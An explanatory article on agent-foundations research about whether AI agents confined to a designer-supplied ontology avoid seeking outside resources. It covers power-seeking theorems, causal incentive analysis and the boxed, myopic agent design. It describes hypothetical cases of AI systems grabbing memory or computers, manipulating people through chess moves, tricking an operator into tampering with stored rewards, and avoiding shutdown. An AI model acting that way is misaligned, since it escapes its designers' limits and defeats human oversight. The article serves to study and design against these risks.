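# Whether agents restricted to a fixed ontology remain goal-directed

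## The chess engine argument and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent's ontology is its description of its world: the states that world can be in, how the agent's actions change them, and what the agent observes in each. A chess engine has a very small ontology. Programmers supply the board, the pieces and the legal moves, and the engine searches within these for a winning line of play. The best engines play far better than any human, but they do not plan to take over other computers, although more computing power would help them win. The simplest explanation is that their ontology does not include computers.

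Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that studies idealised agents mathematically, have asked whether this would carry over to systems much more capable and general than a chess engine. A restricted agent is designed to optimise only over what a supplied ontology describes. Powerful agents of this kind might plan well without the hazards of an agent that plans about everything, including its own hardware and operators. Opinions differ on how much work it would take to write the ontology, and on whether the resulting agent would still pursue a goal in any ordinary sense.

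### The exchange about chess

Both doubts came up in the comments on Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), an essay about whether intelligence by itself implies the pursuit of goals. It was posted on a discussion site for technical AI safety research and also circulated as *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. One reader noticed that Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which predicts that AI systems with goals will seek resources, uses a chess-playing machine as its motivating example. Such a machine intuitively seems fully goal-directed, yet programs had become superhuman at chess and Go, and nobody had seen one kill the other processes on its computer to free up resources for a better game. The reader thought that a theory that could not explain this did not sound very useful.

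A second reader replied that a chess program must be either not fully goal-directed or somehow limited in its understanding of the world or its rationality. To this reader, it seemed easy to make agents ignorant or indifferent enough to optimise only within the ontology provided and never try to seize more computing power. The reader added that such designs were not yet well understood, and named Stuart Armstrong and Tom Everitt as the main people working on them. The next reply questioned whether specifying an ontology is much easier than specifying the right objective, and gave the example of an agent that maximises the number of diamonds in the physical universe as a hard case. The second reader agreed, and said the intuition that such agents are easy to make was probably wrong.

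The person who stated the optimistic view was not confident in it, but another comment came closer to defending it. This commenter wrote that programmers hard-code an imaginary universe for chess, which nobody can do for diamonds. But a system that learns a model of the world from raw data and improves its own learning methods might still be handled the same way, because most insights about how to learn don't refer to the particular universe the learner is in. Designers could then find human values inside the learned model and point an agent at them. The commenter called this "ontological whitelisting" and expected its safety problems to be solvable. Both sides offered only intuition for their estimates of the difficulty.

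Another reader disputed the observation about chess programs itself, using the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero combines a tree search over future positions with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Tree search uses a lot of memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may shut down a program to free some, not always the one that caused the shortage. A search that spreads very wide early in a game could therefore exhaust the memory and cause the operating system to shut down other programs. The search would then have more memory, evaluate later positions more accurately and win more often, so training would reinforce spreading wide early, even though AlphaZero never represents another process.

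The story is hypothetical, and its author conceded that AlphaZero's network might be unable to detect the benefit and that variants in which the network directly controls the search fit the story better. A reply added that a simple cap on the program's memory would prevent the scenario. Still, the story shows the difference between what a program represents and what its training can reward, which are easy to confuse in the chess example.

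The idea is older than Shah's essay, probably by several years, since it appears in a forum comment that refers to the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The comment used the phrase "restricting the AI's ontology" and asked whether one could write a safe chess program that improved itself without limit. The commenter reasoned that most computer programs do not speculate about how to break out of the machine they run on, because nobody programmed them to model anything beyond their domain. On this view, an AI that models the entire world and maximises some function of it would probably try to break out, but one that models only a subset of the world, with safeguards to keep it that way, might not. The commenter also suggested a weaker restriction, under which the system models the whole world but may not rewrite itself so as to send email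 or make web requests. One reply called that version a lost cause, because people cannot specify what is forbidden well enough to withstand a determined search for loopholes. The same reply found the restricted model more interesting, but warned that useful work in most domains may need knowledge of psychology, business and much else, and that every addition brings a risk of unexpected behaviour.

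### Policies, utility functions and ontologies

An agent, in this literature, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that fixes the choice: for every history of past observations and actions, the policy gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent is usually uncertain what its actions will bring about, it can rank policies by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For a policy π and possible histories h, this is

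EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h).

Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. A sharp move that wins half the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.5. A quieter move that wins 30% of the time, draws 60% and loses 10% has an expected utility of 0.6, so an expected utility maximiser plays the quieter move.

The probabilities in the formula have to come from somewhere, and they come from the ontology. Work on value learning, the problem of having a machine infer what people want, makes the notion exact with a version of the partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the world passes through a series of states and the agent sees only part of each. Once the possible actions and observations are settled, an ontology has four parts:

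- a set of world states;
- a probability distribution over the initial state;
- a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action;
- an observation function, which gives the probabilities of each observation in a given state.

In a small example, a robot vacuum cleaner operates on a row of ten squares. It has three actions (left, right and suck) and two possible observations (clean and dirty). A state consists of the robot's location and whether each square is clean, which makes 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, states. The robot starts on a random square, and each square starts clean with probability one half. Left and right move the robot one square, unless that would take it off the row, in which case it stays put. Suck cleans the current square with probability 0.9. The robot observes whether its current square is clean, but not its location or the condition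 of the other squares.

The utility function adds up the number of clean squares at every step, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the total can never exceed 1,000 even over an endless run. Planning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total. In one reasonable policy, the robot sucks up dirt whenever it observes any, moves left nine times, which is enough to reach the left end from any starting square, and then works its way right.

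A real vacuum cleaner also has a battery, a processor and an owner, but none of the 10,240 states includes them. They are outside variables, meaning features of the real world that the ontology does not describe. The robot's location and the condition of the squares are inside variables. The planner's score for a policy therefore does not depend on whether the policy drains the battery or annoys the owner. The definition also leaves out the agent's own computation. The described world receives actions and returns observations, but it does not contain the process that chooses the actions. This is a defect in a theory of general agents, because real agents run on physical hardware, but it may be what the designers of a restricted agent want.

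Chess fits the same scheme. The states are positions (plus details such as castling rights), the initial state is certain, and the player observes the whole board. The transition function is harder to specify because it has to cover the opponent's replies, and the rules of chess determine which replies are legal but not which are likely. A designer can assume the opponent will make the strongest reply, or the reply the engine itself would make. An engine that instead learns about its opponents uses information about something beyond the board.

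### Two senses of "fixed"

How much that information matters depends on what "fixed ontology" means. In the strong sense, the agent has a fixed state space, as the vacuum cleaner does. Its designers set the states and the rules of change in advance, and the agent never revises them. In the weak sense, the agent has only a fixed language, which means that designers set the notation for its models and the agent may write any model that notation can express.

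Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction due to Ray Solomonoff, uses a fixed programming language. It considers every program that could have generated the observations so far, weights each n-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ, and combines their predictions using these weights. Although the language is fixed, it can describe any world a computer could simulate, including worlds that contain chess players, tournament halls and the computer running the predictor.

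A reply to the older forum comment illustrates the difference with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that plans using Solomonoff's predictions, connected to the world only through a chessboard. The opponent's moves carry a little information beyond the rules of chess. From enough moves, AIXI could build a model of the people it plays, if only to predict their play. If some way of influencing those people led to more wins, AIXI would probably find it. For instance, it might encode in its moves an offer to help any human who would let it win more often. An agent with a fixed state space of chess positions could receive the same moves but would not form such a plan, because none of its states contains a person who might accept the offer.

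A vacuum cleaner that began with a guess at the 0.9 and corrected it from experience would be an intermediate case. It would be revising its rules of change, so it would not have a fixed state space in the strict sense, but its states would still contain only a location and ten squares. The outside variables stay out because the agent cannot add new kinds of thing to its states.

The strong sense limits how general an agent can be, and commenters on Shah's essay disagreed about whether it is too limiting. Shah offered Google Maps as an example of a system that plans well without seeking resources. A reviewer answered that Google Maps operates strictly within the model it was given, whereas a generally intelligent agent has to build a sophisticated model from a fairly uninformed start, and any sufficiently sophisticated model of the world will imply that resources are useful. If the reviewer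 is right, Google Maps and chess engines are safe because they are narrow, and their safety tells us little about general agents. These examples would tell us more if a fixed state space can support more than route-finding and board games.

### Shah's argument about coherence

Shah's essay challenged a different inference, from coherence arguments to goal-directed behaviour. Coherence arguments hold that an agent which breaks certain rules of consistent choice must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. For example, someone who will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana can repeat the cycle forever, losing three pennies each time. A much more intelligent agent would presumably notice such failures before humans could, so it should appear to them to maximise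 expected utility. Many people concluded that it would therefore have goals and pursue them in dangerous ways.

Shah objected that every agent maximises the expectation of some utility function, whatever it does. For any policy, let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal because it receives 1 at every step and any departure from it receives less. If an episode can end early, however, an agent might deviate once to survive and collect more utility later. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction fixed this by keeping the utility at 0 after the first deviation.

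The construction works for a robot that only twitches, or an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody would ordinarily say that either pursues goals. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) gives the reasoning in three lines: any behaviour maximises some utility function, not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply goal-directed behaviour.

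The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the best-known result behind the coherence arguments, shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. In a later comment Shah described this as a way of compressing a list of choices. N outcomes give N(N − 1)/2 pairs to choose between, and infinitely many gambles, but N numbers are enough to recover every choice. The theorem places no limit on what those numbers are, so it does not show that the agent is goal-directed. It constrains behaviour more when the outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single moment than when they are entire histories, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be defined over snapshots.

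Fernandez called the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also found Shah broadly correct, but considered the issue more complex than he had made it. Grace (2021) argued against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, taking goal-directed to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by Elliott Thornley and Dan Hendrycks, challenges the older view on different grounds. It argues that no theorem, including the ones people cite, shows that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy if it fails to maximise expected utility, as the coherence arguments require.

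A later commenter objected that training rewards results, so it will weed out agents whose utility functions favour running in circles. That may well be true, but it counts more against Shah's examples than against his logic, because his point was that some such fact about training has to be added. Shah agreed that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot. He also expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that someone has written down must be fairly simple.

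A chess engine should be goal-directed by that last test, since its programmers specify what counts as a win. By Shah's construction, it also maximises a utility function over everything that happens in the room where it runs. Both descriptions are true of the same engine, so we can't infer from its maximising expected utility whether it will try to acquire more computers. That depends on what its model and utility function cover, and on whether their coverage stays the same as the agent becomes more capable.

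Three questions remain. Can anyone build a highly capable agent that stays within the description its designers give it? Can the designers write that description for anything much richer than a board game? And does the resulting agent pursue a goal in a sense that does not apply equally to a robot that twitches?

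## Why agents seek outside resources, and the ways to prevent it

Omohundro's chess machine illustrates a general argument, which Nick Bostrom later stated as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps to achieve another goal, as most people seek money. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they help with so many final goals that agents with very different aims will tend to share them. The usual example is staying in operation, since a machine that has been switched off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Other candidates include gaining resources and information, reasoning better, keeping options open and preventing changes to one's final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) groups most of these as forms of power, because each increases what the agent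 can bring about.

### The argument, premise by premise

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some things raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for many different goals and in many different situations.
2. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things.
3. They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

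Bostrom's statement combines the claim that something would be useful to an agent with the claim that the agent would pursue it. Thorstad thinks the step from the first to the second is large, and gives himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may decline something useful because getting it would conflict with its other goals.

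According to Tarsney, the argument for catastrophe needs two more premises. The first is that people will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy an agent, that training has removed its default tendencies. This might be true because high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis) and because giving an agent the intended values is difficult. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities and a desire for power would endanger humanity.

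An agent that takes outside resources breaks its restriction even if nobody is harmed, as a chess program would if it took over a university's computers to win a game. The three claims leave out some of the conditions under which an agent would pursue a useful resource. The agent must be able to learn, from its model or from experience, that the resource helps. The resource must also serve the agent's goal, and it may be of little use for a modest one. Someone who wants one cup of coffee does not need a data centre. Finally, the agent needs an action that obtains the resource, and an ordinary chess engine has no action that obtains computing power.

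### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises the idea using Markov decision processes, which are like the vacuum cleaner's world except that the agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. V*(s) is the highest expected discounted sum the agent can achieve from state s.

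Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The expectation E averages over a probability distribution on reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

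A small graph from the paper shows how this works. The agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. Another leads to the left room, which has two main states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return to L1 immediately. The third leads to the right room, which has main states R1 and R2, and there the agent can stay in either state or move between them. Neither room has a way back to the junction.

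Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent collects the same reward forever, so the power of that state is the average draw, 1/2. From R1 the agent can settle in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. From L1 it does a little worse, because it can collect the larger of the two rewards only on every other step and must collect L1's reward on the steps in between. The power of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

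These values depend on how the rewards are distributed. If the agent receives a reward only in the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues used the symmetries of the graph to get a result that holds for every distribution. Following a policy from a given state produces a visit distribution, which records the discounted time the agent spends in each state. Suppose some relabelling, made by swapping pairs of states, turns every visit distribution available from s′ into one available from s. Then the options at s contain a copy of the options at s′.

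Here the relabelling swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and alternating between L1 and L2 becomes alternating between R1 and R2. The room on the right offers more options because the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

Turner and colleagues prove that under this condition s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if you take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, at least as many reassignments give s more power as give s′ more. A companion theorem about actions implies that, counted the same way, going right at the junction is optimal at least as often as going left.

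For example, the agent goes left if L1 and L2 each have a reward of 1 and the other states have nothing, and it goes right if the rewards are swapped between the rooms. But suppose R2 has a reward of 1, L1 has 0.6 and the other states have nothing. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, goes right and stays in R2. After the swap, L2 has the reward of 1 and R1 has the 0.6. The agent can spend only half its time in L2, for an average of 0.5, so it still goes right.

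As a corollary, if an agent that maximises its long-run average reward can reach several states where it could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one, because the others outnumber it. Designers often model shutdown as a single state with no exit. Avoiding shutdown is then optimal for most reward functions, in the special sense of "most".

The theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. Turner and colleagues note that trained policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable, and they do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power. The definition of power also does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 instead of 2/3 but has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. This can happen because power averages how much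 the agent can gain across all goals, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals it is best for.

### Power relative to a description

The definition of power averages over reward functions on a given list of states. Neither the rewards nor the transitions depend on variables outside that list, so those variables don't affect power. Turner and colleagues apply their corollary to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but not its usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final state it cannot leave. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive. But the states are configurations of the maze, so the result gives no reason to expect the player to protect the console from a power cut.

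Power also depends on which actions the agent knows about. In another of their examples, going left leads to two possible endings that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that has mapped the whole environment has more power on the right, but one that will never find the two rare actions has more power on the left, where it can reach two endings instead of one.

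A chess engine's states are positions, and the resources within them are pieces and mobility, the number of useful moves available. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) begins with the example of a chess player, human or machine, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. A queen helps with nearly any plan in chess, as money does in ordinary life. An agent restricted to a fixed ontology therefore still has instrumental goals, but they all concern things in that ontology.

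The theorem only partly explains a chess engine's behaviour, because it is about how many reward functions lead to a behaviour, and the engine's designers have chosen one reward function. The engine seeks material because material usually helps it win, and it gives up its queen when the sacrifice forces checkmate. Still, this is how the instrumental convergence argument would lead us to expect an agent to behave if its world were a chessboard. The fact that the engine doesn't plan to seize computers is therefore weak evidence against the argument.

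### Objections to the theorem, and replies

Thorstad doubts that theorems like this one support fears about power-seeking AI. He first objects to the word "power". In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, so an agent that values shutdown above all else can gain power by shutting itself down. This is different from having control over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

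He also objects to counting reward functions as if designers had no influence over which one an agent gets. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning moral value among these acts would favor something other than helping, but this gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent person to attack her.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example uses the theorem's method of counting states to challenge it. The example replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in each of which the agent might, for instance, count sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A sophisticated agent might see that all these states are much the same,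 in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Alternatively, agents might enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless.

The example is especially relevant to agents with a fixed ontology because it shows that the count depends on how someone has divided the world into states. A defender of the theorem could reply that only differences that an agent's training might plausibly reward should count. That seems reasonable, but it reintroduces the designers' choices, which the counting argument had left out. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some reassignments are more likely than others, but they add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

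Other objections concern the kind of agent in the models. Thorstad thinks the theorems describe a wise fool, clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to the informal argument that misaligned agents, whose goals differ from what people want, will seek power. An agent that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. The argument needs agents that greatly undervalue human control, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told only to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can identify the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent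 would act, and trained systems have sometimes gone outside the rules of a game to win.

Tarsney defends a more modest version of the thesis in reply to Thorstad's earlier paper and similar doubts from Dmitri Gallow. His agents face finite decision trees and may assign any utilities to the final outcomes, so he does not need to assume that rewards add up over time. He models ignorance about their goals as a randomly drawn utility function, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one branch offers every prospect that another does, plus others, an expected utility maximiser can do at least as well on the larger branch, whatever its goals.

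Often, though, each branch offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that we can't rank all the options an agent might face by power or by any other convergent instrumental goal, so the thesis may predict little until we know something about the agent's final goals. It predicts more when an option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little to gain from choosing another option.

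None of these objections removes the original worry about the chess machine, which has exactly the goal its designers chose. Thorstad is probably right that much depends on what designers do, and restricting the agent's ontology is one option.

### Ignorance, indifference and confinement

Let the full state of the world be a pair (x, y), where x contains the inside variables and y the outside variables. In chess, x would be the position and the result of the game, and y would include the computers in the building. Designers can then restrict an agent in three ways:

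- Ignorance: the agent's model gives probabilities for future values of x, given its actions, and does not contain y.
- Indifference: the agent's utility function depends only on x. Any two histories with the same x have the same utility, whatever happens to y.
- Confinement: the agent has no action that changes y early enough for the change to affect its utility.

These definitions overlap. A planner whose model omits y cannot base its utilities on y, so an ignorant planner is also indifferent. But an indifferent agent may know a great deal about y. Confinement depends on the agent's real situation, so even an agent that understands its surroundings perfectly can be confined.

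Formal designs that build on these ideas include counterfactual planning, in which the agent plans in a deliberately altered model of the world, and Boxed Myopic AI, which seals the agent off until its task is over.

A theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad restates in his 2024 paper, suggests that making an agent indifferent to outside resources won't stop it from taking them, though indifference seems the most natural restriction. A chess player that doesn't care about computers, for example, might not leave them alone. The theorem describes an agent that divides its resources among several regions of the universe and adds up the utility it gets from each. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can take resources from it that would yield more utility elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If the agent has some concern for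 the region, but the region's condition can never change the agent's utility by more than c, the agent will still strip the region whenever it can gain more than c by doing so.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising and notes that designers could give a high weight to the region where humans live. That is a fair reply when the theorem is used to predict what AI systems in general will do. It doesn't help with an agent designed to be indifferent to everything outside its description, because the designers have already set the weight of everything outside to zero.

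### The causal criterion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for where indifference fails. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the agent's decision D, its utility U, and other variables. An arrow from one node to another represents a direct causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop.

The test concerns what they call an instrumental control incentive. Take an optimal policy and the decision it makes, and imagine that one variable X instead takes the value it would have had under another decision d. Everything else still responds to the decision the agent actually made. Write U(X_d) for the resulting utility. In the version of the definition that Carey and colleagues use, the agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative d for which

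E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

In other words, part of what the agent gains or loses by its choice reaches it through X.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive, under some choice of probabilities, if and only if it contains a directed path from D to X and on to U. Even with this path, a particular agent may not have the incentive, because the effect may be zero in its case.

Carey and colleagues point out that a chess player would always benefit from the opponent's immediate resignation, so an earlier definition counted this as an incentive even when the player could do nothing to cause it. The newer definition requires that the agent can influence the variable as well as benefit from it, and confinement works by removing that influence.

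Indifference removes any direct arrow from an outside variable to U, but it leaves indirect paths in place. If computing power affects the result of a game and the result determines utility, then a path runs from the decision to utility through computing power and the result. Indifference is enough by itself only in a closed domain, where nothing outside the description affects what happens inside it. Chess is not closed in this sense, because computing power affects which moves the player finds, even though it doesn't change the position that follows from a given move. The player's thinking is not part of the game's description.

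Changing the objective can sometimes remove the longer route too. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and receives a reward for each click. Posts influence a user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. It might show upsetting posts because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the change no longer affects the reward. A comparable chess program would receive a reward for the result it would have achieved on its original hardware, which someone would have to estimate.

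The criterion does not rule out side effects. Even if an agent has no incentive to control something, every optimal policy might still affect it. The diagrams also do not show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws them must know the causal relationships. For a decision about acquiring computing power, these relationships are simple enough to work through with numbers.

### An illustration with computing power

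In this example, which uses invented figures, a chess program can play at once and win with probability 0.60, or it can first acquire more computing power. Acquiring it takes time, and there is a 10% chance that the program forfeits the game on the clock. Otherwise it wins with probability 0.90, so its overall chance of winning with the extra computing power is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The program's utility is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The table compares three planners.

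| Planner | Value of playing at once | Value of acquiring first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.60 | 0.81 | Acquire |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.54 | Play |
| Confined | 0.60 | Not available | Play |

The indifferent planner places no value on having computing power, but it understands what the power does and acquires more because it values winning. The ignorant planner can take the same action, but its model includes the clock and not computers. It therefore predicts a 10% risk of losing on time with no improvement in its play, and values the action at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The confined planner may understand everything the indifferent one does, but it has no way to obtain the computers.

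The number 0.54 also appears in Everitt and colleagues' test. The optimal decision is to acquire, with an expected utility of 0.81. If only computing power were set to the value it would have had under immediate play, the program would still risk running out of time but would win only 60% of the remaining games, for an expected utility of 0.54. The difference of 0.27 is what the program gains by controlling computing power, and it is exactly what the ignorant planner leaves out of its calculation.

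### A learner that does not represent computers

Ignorance protects the planner because the planner gets its values from a model that designers supplied. Now take a learner with no model at all. It keeps the average result of each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average, but it tries the other one in one game out of twenty. After the nth attempt at an action, with result r, it updates the average Q by the rule

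Q ← Q + (r − Q)/n.

Suppose the learner initially prefers to play immediately. In 1,000 games, it does so about 950 times and wins about 570 of those games, an average of 0.60. It acquires computing power about 50 times and wins about 40 of those games, an average close to 0.81. This gap is more than three times its standard error, so the learner is unlikely to miss it. It soon switches to acquiring computing power in almost every game.

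The learner stores only an average and a count for each action. Nothing in its memory represents a computer or explains why one action works better. The hypothetical story about AlphaZero's memory use relied on the same effect, and the arithmetic shows that the agent needs to understand very little for it to occur. Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to analyse systems that training has optimised in a real environment. For such systems, the important path is the one in the environment, which can exist even if the agent's own model leaves out the variable in the middle.

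The result depends, however, on how the learner assigns credit. Some learners value an action by their current estimate for the position it leads to, without waiting for the final result. Suppose such a learner distinguishes states only by the arrangement of the pieces. After it acquires computing power, the board looks the same, so it values acquiring at 0.9 times its estimate for that board. This is always lower than the estimate itself, so the learner keeps preferring to play at once. If its states also include the clock, the position with less time remaining is a separate state. The learner reaches that state only after acquiring computing power, so the clock, an inside variable, stands in for the outside one. The learner wins 90% of the time from there, which raises the value of acquiring to 0.81 again.

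The same thing can happen to a planner that starts with a supplied model and corrects its probabilities from experience, like the vacuum cleaner that learned how often its suction worked. Such a planner can learn that a certain action tends to precede wins even if its states don't include computers. The most reliable ways to keep an agent ignorant of the action's benefit are therefore to fix the rules for how states change along with the states, or to let it learn only in a simulation where the action has no benefit.

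Confinement works for both planners and learners, because neither can take an action it does not have. But designers have to find in time every action that can affect the outside variable, which is hard when ordinary moves can have effects beyond the board. For example, AIXI might encode an offer in its moves.

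## Formal designs for agents that stay within bounds

Designers can confine an agent without finding every action that has outside effects if they make sure those effects come too late to matter to the agent. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) do this by putting an agent that cares only about the near future in a sealed room, a design they call Boxed Myopic AI.

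### Boxed Myopic AI

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges, and the agent chooses its actions to maximise only the total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 for every remaining step. The computer has no connection to the outside, and the walls are meant to block every known way for information to escape. Such a room would be elaborate, but a large company could afford one.

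The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who must first leave the room. By then the episode's rewards are final, so power over the outside world cannot increase them. In terms of the causal criterion, no path runs from a decision through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. A chess program in this room could not use other people's computers until its game was over. It might well know about them, though, since a capable agent would infer that an outside world exists without observing it directly.

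This describes how the room works, but the agent acts on what it has learned about the room, and its experience may not show which model is correct. The rewards are stored as numbers in the computer's memory, so one model might predict the reward that the operator enters and another the number that the memory finally holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. An agent that adopted the second might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the stored numbers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties does not guarantee a well-behaved agent.

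### The memory penalty and the theorem

Their remedy is to make the agent prefer models that need little memory during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine can compute only on a tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can also use an unlimited tape. Nothing leaves the room during an episode, so an accurate model can wait until the episode ends to compute what happened outside. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events as they happen, which should take extra cells.

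Before it sees any evidence, the agent gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024 if β is 1/2, and by ten billion if β is 1/10. The agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule and plans each episode using whichever model is then most probable.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that the episode's actions cannot influence by way of the outside world. Their safety theorem is

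lim(β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent's model is always benign) = 1.

The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs. With enough experience, the agent's most probable model predicts accurately for the actions the agent actually takes. If β is small enough, the agent will also very probably stop choosing models that use more memory than the true one. An accurate model that is not benign would need more memory than that, so from some point on the agent doesn't choose one.

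The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes, and for any particular β it allows some chance of failure. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the early episodes. They argue that the agent should quickly learn that its rewards stop when the door opens, which people can demonstrate to it, and that this should happen long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

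The assumption is plausible for the most obvious models, because tracking a room and a city takes more memory than tracking the room alone. But it has to hold for every accurate model, including strange ones that do not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence on the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network, measured by its widest layer, from those that scored above the median, and compared this width with the number of variables in the task's state. The width was 8 for a pendulum with 3 variables, 400 for a two-legged walker with 24 variables, and 1,600 for a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables.

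Larger tasks tended to need larger networks, but the fourfold gap between the two walking tasks shows that task size is not the only factor. The width of a network that controls a walking robot is also a very indirect measure of the memory a model of the robot would need. Cohen and colleagues claim only that the assumption can be tested, and they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to what the theorem requires. Nobody has run the design itself.

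### What the boxed agent can do

A second theorem concerns ability. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the agent's actions. The probability of this is

p = min{1, η · IG},

where IG is the information the agent expects to gain from such an episode, about both the world and the mentor, and η is a constant. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only so much for it to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value, and p therefore falls towards zero. The mentor may never be entirely free of the job, because a probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem and still lead to infinitely many calls, further and further apart.

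In the long run, the agent's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues suspect that it would be far higher, since no human learns everything there is to learn from human observations. As a speculative example, an operator who supplied enough data about cancer might get research proposals that the mentor could never have written.

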